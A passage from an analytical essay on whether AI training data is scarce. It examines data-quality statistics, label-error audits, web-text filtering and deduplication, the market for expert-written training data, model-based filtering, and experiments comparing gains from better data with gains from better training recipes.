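Lee and Triolo's argument was about commercial records. The most quoted statistic on these is that only 3 percent of companies' data meets basic quality standards. It comes from a September 2017 Harvard Business Review article by Tadhg Nagle, Thomas Redman and David Sammon, as Torpey (2017) reported in *Only 3% of Companies' Data Meets Basic Quality Standards*.

Nagle explained the method in the Irish Times article *Reviewing your data quality is more important now than ever*. A manager takes the last 100 records a department used or created, such as customer orders, and picks 10 to 15 critical fields. Two or three colleagues who know the data then spend at most 30 seconds on each record, marking obvious errors in red. The score is the number of records with no marked errors. *Assessing data quality* (2020), a later peer-reviewed article on the research, reports 75 such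 assessments over two years and treats a score of 97 or more as acceptable. Only 3 percent of the scores, or two of the 75, were that high.

The famous figure is therefore a share of assessments and doesn't directly measure how much data is bad. On average, 47 percent of the records had at least one critical error. People often confuse the two numbers. IRM UK's *Data Quality*, for example, cites the same article for the claim that 97 percent of records contained critical errors, about twice the real figure.

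The standard is also very strict, because a single error makes the whole record fail. If each record has 12 critical fields and errors fall on them at random, a department with the average score of 53 has about 5 percent of its fields wrong. To score 97, it could have only about 0.25 percent wrong.

The sample was not random, and descriptions of the participants differ. KMWorld's *Data quality goes mainstream* describes them as managers from companies and government agencies who were attending executive training courses, while Torpey describes them as chief executives of Irish companies. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Seizing Opportunity in Data Quality*, Redman describes them as executives who reviewed their own departments' work. He concludes in the same article that the vast majority of data is "simply unacceptable".

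The scores came from people who judged whether the records were good enough for everyday business, and nobody tested what a model could learn from them. Records may be unusable for the department's own purposes but still usable for training. For example, a wrong postcode can send a parcel to the wrong place, but it hardly affects a model that forecasts demand from dates and quantities.

More recent figures from vendors measure opinions about data rather than errors in it. In October 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services and Cloudera published a survey of 230 executives involved in decisions about data for AI. Cloudera sells data-management software, so it has a commercial interest in the answers. Only 7 percent of the executives called their company's data completely ready for AI, and 27 percent said it was not ready at all. The most common obstacle, named by 56 percent, was data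 scattered across systems that are hard to connect. Sheehan would have counted this as a problem of access, since the records themselves may be good.

### Labelled datasets

Labelled data is easier to audit, because each example has an answer that a person can check. The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), covers ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Trained models flagged labels that were probably wrong, and five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

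On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. These are lower bounds because workers checked only the labels that models had flagged. Datasets built with more care generally had lower error rates, which fits the argument that good data takes labour.

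Some of the errors were matters of interpretation. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 pictures tested from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In about half of these, a majority agreed with the label that the models had suggested. In another 597, they saw both the object in the original label and the one the models had suggested, so the original label was incomplete but not false.

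The audit is more than five years old and predates today's language models. It also concentrated on test sets, which developers use to measure a finished model, although training sets can contain the same kinds of error. Its results do not support the claim that much labelled data is unusable. In nine of the ten datasets, more than 90 percent of the labels were apparently right, and correcting or removing the bad labels in ImageNet and a smaller image set did not change the ranking of models.

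### Removed is not the same as useless

A retention rate measures only how much text a developer chose to keep. The rates for web text are much lower than the error rates for records and labels, but this does not show that most web text is bad. Developers discard text because it is wrong or broken, because they already have a copy, because it does not suit the task, or because it scored below a threshold. These reasons differ greatly in how well they support the premise that much collected data cannot be used.

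Wrong data is the most direct evidence that some collected data cannot be used, but the web seems to contain fairly little of it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages containing keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects, then used the language model GPT-5 mini to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject, and no page contradicted the answer in world religions. This was a small check on exam questions with settled answers, so pages about politics or miracle cures could well contain more errors.

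Broken text, such as strings of keywords or leftover menus, also supports the premise. The quality rules removed 8 percent of tokens in FLUX's count and 15 percent in Mohri and colleagues' sample. These figures are only a rough guide to how much text is broken, because the rules miss some bad text and, as Su and colleagues found, remove a fair amount of good text. Low-quality text can also sometimes be repaired. Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite 403 billion tokens of their lowest-scoring text and got 336 billion new tokens.

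Deleting a duplicate loses almost nothing, because one copy stays. Duplicates make the volume of a collection overstate how much a model can learn from it, but they are not bad data. The Olmo 3 developers regard a high number of copies as weak evidence of quality, and Vinagre and colleagues recorded how many copies each page had so that developers could train on widely copied pages more often.

Irrelevant text makes up the largest share by far, because most of what the English projects removed was in other languages. Such text is unfit only for a particular purpose, like the German essay in an English corpus. Gowtham and colleagues moved their non-English pages to a separate collection instead of deleting them. Vinagre and colleagues excluded Brazilian websites because they wanted European Portuguese.

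The fact that text fell below a filter's threshold is hardly any evidence that it cannot be used. DCLM's classifier kept the top 10 percent of the documents that reached it. Li and colleagues also tried keeping 15 and 20 percent, and the average score on 22 tests fell slightly, from 41.0 to 39.8 and 38.7 respectively. However, each of these models trained on only 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion, so about 98 percent of the pool would have gone unused even if every page had been excellent. The threshold selected the best pages for a limited amount of training, and Mohri and colleagues found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, can gain from the text that such filters discard.

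A high rate of loss also does not necessarily remove the advantage of having more data. If two developers each discard 98 percent of their text, the one that began with twice as much still has twice as much at the end. Duplicates are an exception, because larger collections tend to contain a higher share of them. Gowtham and colleagues lost 39 percent of their filtered tokens to duplicates across two crawls from late 2025, while the Olmo 3 developers lost 75 percent of their filtered documents across 104 crawls. The two projects used different methods and units, but the gap is consistent with each additional crawl adding less new text than the one before.

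## The work and skill of preparing data

Turning a raw web crawl into a training set takes several steps, and at each one a developer can lose good text or let in bad text. The second premise is that the labour and skill for this work are scarce, which depends on what they cost and how much of the work a machine can do.

Suppose a heating engineer has written a 600-word web page on how to bleed a radiator. It includes a list of tools, a small table of boiler pressures and a question from a school science exam about why hot water rises. The developer of an English-language model would presumably want to train on it.

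### One web page through the pipeline

A crawler stores the page as code, in which the engineer's text sits among menus, a cookie notice and links. An extraction program then estimates which blocks belong to the article. Strict settings may drop the pressure table, because its rows of short cells look much like a menu, while looser settings may keep the cookie notice along with the table. Someone has to decide which mistake does more harm. A missing table produces no error message, so the developer finds out by comparing the output with the original pages, or much later, when the model handles tables poorly.

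A language classifier then estimates how likely the page is to be in English. German part names might lower the estimate to 0.6, and if the developer has set the cut-off at 0.65, the page is discarded. A lower cut-off would keep it but let in more non-English text. Since the finished corpus doesn't contain the rejected pages, somebody has to read a sample of them to see how many useful pages the cut-off removes.

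The next step is to apply cleaning rules. *TBDFILTERING*, a Google paper by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), recalls that the early web corpus C4 dropped every line that lacked closing punctuation. This rule removes menus, but it would also delete the engineer's tool list and leave instructions that refer to tools the page no longer names. Rules that accept or reject whole pages avoid this damage, but as *RefineX* points out, they cannot repair part of a page. A Tsinghua University Press textbook chapter, *训练数据的采集与清洗*, suggests measuring noise partly by counting special characters. The radiator page would score well on this measure, but a good page of chemical formulas might not.

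Suppose too that another site has copied the page and added a 100-word introduction. To detect this, a program can divide each page into overlapping runs of five words. The original has 596 runs and the copy has 696, including all 596 from the original. The number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs in the two pages gives a similarity of 596/696, or about 0.86.

Comparing billions of pages in pairs would take far too long, so developers often use a shortcut called MinHash. It turns every run into a scrambled number and keeps the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so repeating the process with many different scramblings gives a good estimate of that similarity. The developer still has to set the threshold for calling pages duplicates. The program treats the two radiator pages as duplicates at 0.8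 but keeps both at 0.9. The developer also needs a rule for which copy to keep, because the copying site may have lost the table.

One missed duplicate does little harm, but tens of thousands can ruin a model. A former executive of a Chinese model developer described such a case in *BAT 集体重做「AI 预训练」，补「脏数据」的坑*, a September 2026 Leiphone article whose four main sources appear under pseudonyms. A mid-sized developer had added a batch of technical blogs to its pretraining corpus. Many turned out to be machine-generated pages from scraper sites, with the same paragraph repeated tens of thousands of times. Partway through training, the model began to parrot text in tests. By the time the team found the cause, it had used tens of thousands of processor-hours, and it had to scrap the run. If a processor rents for $3 an hour, 50,000 hours cost $150,000, which a model developer can afford, so the weeks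 of lost time may have done more damage than the expense.

A quality classifier then scores the remaining pages. A filter like GPT-3's would mark the engineer's page down for its chatty tone and for addressing the reader as "you", while an educational filter might score it higher. The developer has to choose which qualities the classifier should score highly and where to set the threshold. A poor choice can raise scores on some tests and lower them on others. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models on text chosen by the *FineWeb-Edu* classifier, scores on the ARC science questions rose by an average of 11 percent relative to unfiltered text, but scores on five of the other seven tests fell slightly.

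An exam question in the training corpus may also appear in a test that the developer uses to measure the model, and the model may then remember the answer. A program can search the corpus for runs of words that also occur in the test, but someone has to decide how long a run counts as a match. If the minimum is too short, the program flags ordinary phrases, and if it is too long, the program misses reworded questions. Unlike the other errors, leaving test questions in the corpus makes the model look better. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes Chinese data companies that sell training packs drawn from the same sources as public tests, or reword test questions to raise a customer's scores.

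Finally, the developer decides how often the model trains on each kind of text. If home-repair pages have a weight of 0.2, the engineer's page has a one in five chance of being included. If they have a weight of 3, the model trains on the page three times. Developers can compare mixtures by training small models on them, but they have to assume that the best mixture for a small model also suits a large one. If it doesn't, the large model may be good at chemistry and weak on practical advice, and correcting that takes more training.

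### Late errors and the 80 percent

In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google introduced the term "data cascade" for a chain of harms that starts with an early data problem and surfaces late. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, they interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses, such as health care and farming, in India, East and West Africa and the United States. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 percent had experienced two or more in a single project. The interviews predate today's language models and did not measure how much harm the cascades caused, but they suggest that people who build AI for a living regularly discover data errors late.

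Estimates of how much time data preparation takes are less certain than people usually suggest. The best-known figure is that analysts spend 80 percent of their time finding and cleaning data. In *See You in a Month*, Stumborg (2019) supports this figure with his own conversations with intelligence, cost and other analysts. He also jokes that a two-day answer takes a month because the data takes 28 days, which would put the share at 93 percent.

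A common source for the figure is a 2016 survey of about 80 data scientists by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling. The report gave 60 percent for cleaning and organising data and 19 percent for collecting it, a total of 79 percent. But its heading was "What data scientists spend the most time doing", so the percentages may be shares of people who said each task took the most time, not shares of working time. In 2020, the software company Anaconda surveyed more than 2,000 people, who reported spending an average of 45 percent of their time loading and cleaning data.

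In an article that Qing Yun (2026) translated as *AI的智能程度取决于其背后的数据*, a data engineer with sixteen years' experience estimates that preparing data takes 60 to 70 percent of a typical AI project's schedule. In the engineer's example, a retailer's model forecast a 400 percent rise in demand for a product discontinued eight months earlier. It took three days to trace the fault to a source system that had never marked discontinued products as inactive.

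About half seems a safer estimate than 80 percent for the share of time spent preparing data. None of these figures comes from developers of the most advanced models. Nor does the time spent on a task show that the skill is scarce, since many people spend most of their working day on tasks that plenty of others could do.

### Data that people make to order

Scarcity is easier to see in data that people create specifically for training, because that data has a price. For years, most of it was labels on pictures and text. Later, companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write the replies a helpful assistant would give and to rate a model's replies. Much of the demand has since moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026),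 suppliers now sell the tasks, the simulated software they are carried out in, and the checkers.

Programming suits this method because a computer can test whether code runs. A computer can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging such work. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to make training data. She and several hundred others made up requests a user might send to a chatbot. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for judging any answer. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

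PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys who do this kind of work. That rate is not typical. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform, for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents. Chinese buyers more often pay by the item.

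| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of a US attorney's time | $400 | PYMNTS |
| An hour in law, medicine or finance, US | $24 to $300 | AITraining.jobs |
| One record of a user's behaviour, China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | Huxiu |
| One full recording of a work task, China | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu |
| One expert-written item, China | 1,000 to 2,000 yuan ($150 to $300) | Leiphone |
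| A comparable item, US | $10,000 to $20,000 | Leiphone |

The last two rows come from one man, who runs business for a Chinese data supplier. He was complaining that his customers pay too little, so his American figure deserves some suspicion.

The market for training data is large, but estimates of its size conflict. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine investigation that put each major AI lab's spending on data made by people at roughly $1 billion a year, and a market-research estimate of $3.77 billion for all data collection and labelling in 2024. According to Huxiu, Forbes put Surge AI's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, which would be almost a third of that total. Estimates for China also differ. Huxiu puts the country's budget for high-end data at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million). American labelling firms receive about $500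 million a year from China's six biggest labs, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Both figures can be right only if Huxiu's excludes foreign suppliers or covers a narrower kind of data.

A financial document obtained by The Information gives firmer figures for Mercor, with revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 (Qie Zi, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91 percent of it came from developers of large models. The $2 billion in "annual recurring revenue" attributed to Mercor (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*) is June's revenue multiplied by twelve. Investors expect much more growth. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November, its chief executive announced (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human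 intelligence for the entire economy*). A smaller supplier, AfterQuery, was valued at $300 million in April and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that number held throughout the period, the average contractor earned about $525 a week, which is less than 12 hours' pay at the $45 an hour that first drew Katya's attention. Most of the contractors therefore either work part-time or earn much less per hour than the attorneys.

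Katya's experience is also evidence against a general shortage. She was out of work when she took the job, and the company paused the project two days after she started, then cancelled it. Employers don't usually treat scarce staff this way. Specialists with years of training are harder to find, but developers compete for them mainly with hospitals and law firms, which would pay for the same knowledge even if nobody trained models.

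Checking the work may be the scarcer skill. Huxiu describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work received only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5 percent of the labels were done carefully and the other 95 percent were filler, which a buyer who inspected only the start of the delivery would miss. Chinese developers have begun to train models with and without a supplier's data, measure the difference, and blacklist suppliers whose data adds nothing. This is a much better check, but each comparison uses compute and a researcher's time.

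Leading developers also run into faulty data. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks vetted by human reviewers, after it inspected 138 of them and found material faults in 59.4 percent. The inspected tasks were a minority of the set, so the overall rate could be lower, but the earlier expert review still missed many faults.

### Budgets, staff and the wrong targets

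Leiphone's sources say money and production capacity now hold back data work in China, and capacity is the tighter limit. Recruiters told the site there are too few people for data cleaning, engineering and research, and for building pipelines. Companies used to class these as support jobs, and demand for them rose only recently. This is direct evidence for the premise, although recruiters benefit from talk of shortages and Leiphone gives no numbers for vacancies or pay.

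The supplier who complained about prices also gave a rough split of training budgets that circulates in the industry. Of every 100 yuan, 40 go to compute, 30 to talent, 20 to advertising and 10 to data. This is hearsay from someone who would like data's share to be larger, and advertising is an odd item in a training budget. The 30 yuan for talent may also include data engineers' salaries, which would bring the cost of data work above 10 yuan. A cheap input can still be the bottleneck, so a small share of the budget does not show that data matters little.

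Leiphone's account attributes some of the damage to management. A data specialist at a leading Chinese developer recalled that in the early years of pretraining, most people thought having plenty of data was enough, even if some of it was a little worse. Teams collected whatever they could, and their models got stuck at scores of 60 or 70 while foreign models reached 90. He called it absurd to judge a data team by volume alone, because the team can then meet its target with junk.

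Strict targets can also fail. Leiphone repeats a press report that Tencent's Hunyuan team had vague labelling rules but very strict standards for accepting the results. To meet those standards, staff produced large amounts of unusable data, and Tencent eventually formed a new team to clean the data from the start.

The large companies have since moved data work up the hierarchy. Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that ByteDance made AI data a top-level department in August 2026, and that Tencent put its chief AI scientist in direct charge of the data department in September. These changes show that executives now see data as a problem, but they don't yet show whether the new structures work.

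The same data specialist said there were few secret recipes. The job is mostly drudgery, which involves starting with the most important data and improving it in stages until data worth 60 points is worth 90. If he is right, companies are short of patience and competent staff more than genius. They can hire and train such staff in a year or two.

### Models that do the sorting

Much of this drudgery now falls to models. Busa-Fekete and colleagues sum up the history of filtering as a move from hand-written rules, which need constant adjustment, to classifiers that learn from a larger model's judgements. Asking a large model about every document would give better judgements but cost too much for billions of pages. Their own method, TBDFiltering, tries to get nearly the same result from far fewer questions:

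1. A program splits long documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers.
2. It groups similar chunks, then merges the groups into larger ones, to form a tree six levels deep.
3. Starting at the top, it draws 100 chunks from a group and has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score each from 0 to 5.
4. If the average is high enough, it keeps the whole group, and if it is low enough, it discards the group. Otherwise it moves down to the smaller groups inside and repeats the process.

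The method works if similar texts tend to have similar quality, and the team found that scores varied less within groups than across the whole collection. Gemini had to process fewer than 10 percent of the chunks. For the 5.85 billion documents of the FineWeb corpus, that could still mean several hundred million requests.

The team trained models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Filtering raised the average score on eight tests by 1 to 5 percent. One of the three source corpora, C4, has only 173 billion tokens, so either the filter removed almost nothing there or the team repeated some text. The method did at least as well as the *FineWeb-Edu* classifier, but the two relied on different large models for their scores, and the team calls the comparison inconclusive.

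People still made the important decisions. They wrote or picked the instructions that defined good text for Gemini, and set the thresholds after looking at the scores of 100,000 sample chunks. They kept a group if its average score was at least 1 out of 5 under instructions that favoured educational text, or at least 3 under general instructions.

The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't replace this judgement. On a scale from 0 to 1, it promises that the average quality of the kept text will be at least

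t − √(ln(1.3K/δ)/N)

where t is the threshold for keeping a group, K is the number of groups in the final division, N is the number of samples per group and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With t = 0.2, as in the educational version, N = 100, a 5 percent chance of failure and just ten groups, the result is about −0.04. Quality cannot fall below zero anyway, so the guarantee is empty. In practice the team used a less cautious statistical method, and the case for the filter rests on the test scores.

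Filters of this kind make the skill less scarce. A small team can now pay for a large model to judge its data, where it once needed people who had spent years tuning rules. AI agents, which write and run programs on their own, should reduce the scarcity further. An agent can write an extractor for the radiator page, compare its output with the original and fix the missing table, because the original shows what the output should contain. It can also read rejected pages and trace a duplicated paragraph to its source, which might have saved the scrapped run.

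Choosing a mixture or a quality threshold is harder to hand over to an agent, because nobody knows whether the choice was good until a model has trained on the resulting data. An agent can run those trials too, but each one takes compute, so a developer with more chips can test more choices. Somebody still has to tell the agent what the model is for. Katya did this when she wrote criteria for a good answer. The need for this work is why developers still pay attorneys hundreds of dollars an hour while the price of sorting web pages falls.

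## What better data gains for the same computing power

The third premise is that better data improves a model more than additional raw data does. Testing it requires holding compute fixed and changing only the dataset.

Researchers often express the gain as a compute multiplier, which is the compute a model needs on the old data to reach a given score, divided by the compute it needs on the new data. If a model must train for ten days on ordinary web text to score 50 percent on a test, but only two days on filtered text, the multiplier is 5. Researchers can use the same measure for better training methods, so they can compare the two kinds of gain. The multiplier can change a good deal with the test and the level of compute.

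### Three early datasets

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) made one of the plainest comparisons. They cleaned 96 web crawls to produce FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens. To make a smaller set, FineWeb-Edu, they had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the scores, and kept the 1.3 trillion tokens that the classifier rated highest.

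Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens from one of the sets. The educational text raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, the school science test, from 46 to 57 percent. The MMLU gain is larger than it looks, because guessing among four answers gives 25 percent. The model trained on educational text also reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion, or about 8 times as many.

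These figures exclude the computing power used for filtering. Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 H100 processor-hours. Li and colleagues estimate that training a model with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens takes 3,700. A developer training only one model of that size would therefore use more computing power on filtering than on training, though the filtered text can be reused for many later models.

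Li and colleagues' DCLM project fixes the training code so that only the dataset varies. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of the project's own data averaged 44.1 on 22 tests, while a model of the same size trained on twice as much *FineWeb-Edu* averaged 41.9. The project's final model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, against 66.2 percent for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison with Llama is less controlled because Meta's training recipe differed as well as its data. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain DCLM's results. When Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions they could find in their training text, the score of a smaller run rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 percent.

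Filtering does not always help, though. Li and colleagues tried seven methods on text that had already passed basic cleaning rules, and three of them gave lower scores than leaving the text alone. One of the three used a seemingly sensible measure of quality, keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to.

Penedo and colleagues were similarly surprised when they removed duplicates. They removed every page from a 2013 crawl that also appeared in later crawls, which left about 10 percent of the text. A model trained on this remainder did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The remainder contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online longer than junk.

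### Did phi-1 learn to program or learn the test?

A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had reported a much larger gain in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Their model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python programs. They had GPT-4 judge the educational value of about 100,000 code samples and used the judgements to train a filter, which reduced 35 billion tokens of public code to 6 billion. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of programming textbooks, plus 180 million tokens of exercises that were used in a final stage of training.

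Phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6 percent, or 41.5 percent with a more helpful prompt. Phi-1 was trained on about 50 billion tokens, in about eight passes over its small corpus. Estimated at six FLOPs per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 1/230 of StarCoder's compute.

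Filtering alone had a smaller effect. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2 percent (20 problems solved), even with about 200 billion tokens of training. On filtered code, it reached 17.7 percent (29 problems) with three eighths as much training.

The exercises helped far more, raising the larger model's score from 29 to 51 percent. But they also looked a lot like the test, since both ask for a short Python function that matches a written description. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore divided the HumanEval problems by whether the exercises contained a close match, and retrained the model without the 42,500 exercises that matched most closely.

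| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 without the close matches | StarCoder, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| No close match | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder came almost entirely from problems that resembled phi-1's training exercises, and the two models were about equal on the rest. Copying does not fully explain the lead, since StarCoder also did better on the matched problems, and phi-1 still solved 45.1 percent of the full set after the researchers removed 40 percent of its exercises. On 50 deliberately unusual problems written by a separate team, with GPT-4 grading the answers, phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51 percent.

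The objection weakens the claim that phi-1 was better at programming more than the claim about efficiency, because matching StarCoder on unfamiliar problems with 1/230 of the compute is still a very large gain. Some of that gain comes from specialisation, since phi-1 was trained to write only Python. The 1/230 figure also leaves out the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were needed to make the textbooks and the filter.

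### Seven recipes and seven datasets

None of these comparisons shows how improvements in data rank against improvements in the recipe, meaning the model's design and training procedure. An experiment published in September 2026 separated the two for the years 2019 to 2025.

For each year, the researchers chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. They then trained a model with each recipe on each dataset, for 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs.

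They also trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, to see how the gains changed with compute. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The score was an average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOPs | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
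|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 | about 15 |

The much-quoted figure of 3.24 is the ratio of two compute multipliers, 12.0 and 3.7, at one budget. It does not mean that data caused 3.24 times as much progress. Because the multipliers multiply together, it is fairer to split the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives data about two thirds.

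Even the two-thirds figure assumes that the gains are independent. If they were, newer data and a newer recipe would together have a multiplier of about 44, but the yearly figure for both implies only 15. If the separate gains were both measured from the 2019 starting point, a developer who already had the 2025 recipe would gain a factor of 4 from the 2025 data, while one who already had the data would gain only about 1.25 from the recipe. Data contributes more in either order, but its contribution could be from 4 to 12, depending on which comes first.

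The researchers consider the gains mostly independent because the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores across the grid. That figure covers scores at only one budget, with a single run per combination, so the gains could still overlap considerably in how much compute they save in reaching a given score.

The experiment separates the effect of data quality from that of quantity. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that many tokens without repetition, so the 2025 data did better because of what it contained.

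For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what happens to a developer who does run short. The researchers were also careful about several other limits:

- They covered only pretraining, while many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.
- They left out synthetic data and data written by experts. Most of their datasets were selections from Common Crawl, so the gain came from sorting the same web more skilfully.
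- Much of the work on recipes has gone into keeping very large training runs stable, which is worth nothing in a run that was never going to fail.
- A different choice of recipe or dataset for any year could change the result.

Surprisingly, the Pile, a 2020 collection of 22 sources including medical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers don't think its data was worse. Patents and code do little to improve scores on tests of everyday English questions, and the Pile might well have come out ahead on a programming test.

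### Loss or test scores?

Datasets such as the Pile can also be compared by loss, which is a smoother measure than test scores and needs no exam, but the result depends on the text used to measure it. If each model predicts unseen text from its own dataset, the dataset with the most predictable text gets the lowest loss. For example, a model trained on one page repeated endlessly would have a loss near zero but would learn almost nothing.

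Measuring every model on the same text avoids this problem but creates another. If a filter removes all the advertisements from a training set but the text used for measurement still contains them, a model trained on the filtered set will predict those advertisements badly. This will raise its loss, even if it has become much better at answering questions.

Penedo and colleagues saw this happen with their own datasets. The model trained on FineWeb was generally better at predicting broad web collections, Reddit and 4chan, while the one trained on *FineWeb-Edu* was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and did better on the exams. Someone who wanted a model that is good at science would have chosen the wrong dataset by comparing average performance on web text.

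Developers still track their own progress with this kind of measurement. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. These figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from data, recipe or compute. They also don't measure the effects of training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

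Test scores have the opposite weakness, because developers can choose data to suit the test. *FineWeb-Edu* used Llama 3 to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Scores then rose much more on ARC, which consists of school science questions, than on MMLU. Nobody cheated, but a test of legal reasoning or small talk would probably have shown a smaller gain.

The practice has since become more systematic. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin chose its latest training mixture. The team sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, ran just over 1,000 small training experiments, and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the share given to each group. It had already removed documents that contained test answers. Even so, a mixture chosen for its scores on certain tests will probably show a larger gain on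 those tests than on others.

It is unclear how much tuning to tests inflates the measured gains. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suspects it inflates them only a little, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. Phi-1 fits that view fairly well because it lost most of its lead on unfamiliar problems but kept most of its efficiency.

### What counts as algorithmic progress?

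Forecasters commonly divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else that lowers the compute needed for a given ability. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this label is misleading because a large part of the progress comes from data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that shared his essay, compares this progress to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. Models may do better on tests partly because developers now train them on material that resembles the tests.

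Epoch AI considers this the best case for data it knows of. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and model-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay suppliers such as Surge AI heavily for data. This spending shows that developers value data, but not how much compute the data saves. Millidge also pointed out that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. However, Qwen3's training data was both larger and better suited to the tests, so the example doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. He proposed settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data, which is essentially what the September 2026 experiment did.

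The main evidence for algorithms comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, then projected the results to the compute budgets of 2023. This accounted for a factor of about 3,360:

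- The switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a factor of 352.
- Better balance between model size and data, which was Chinchilla's lesson, gave 3.7.
- All the other changes they counted gave 2.6.

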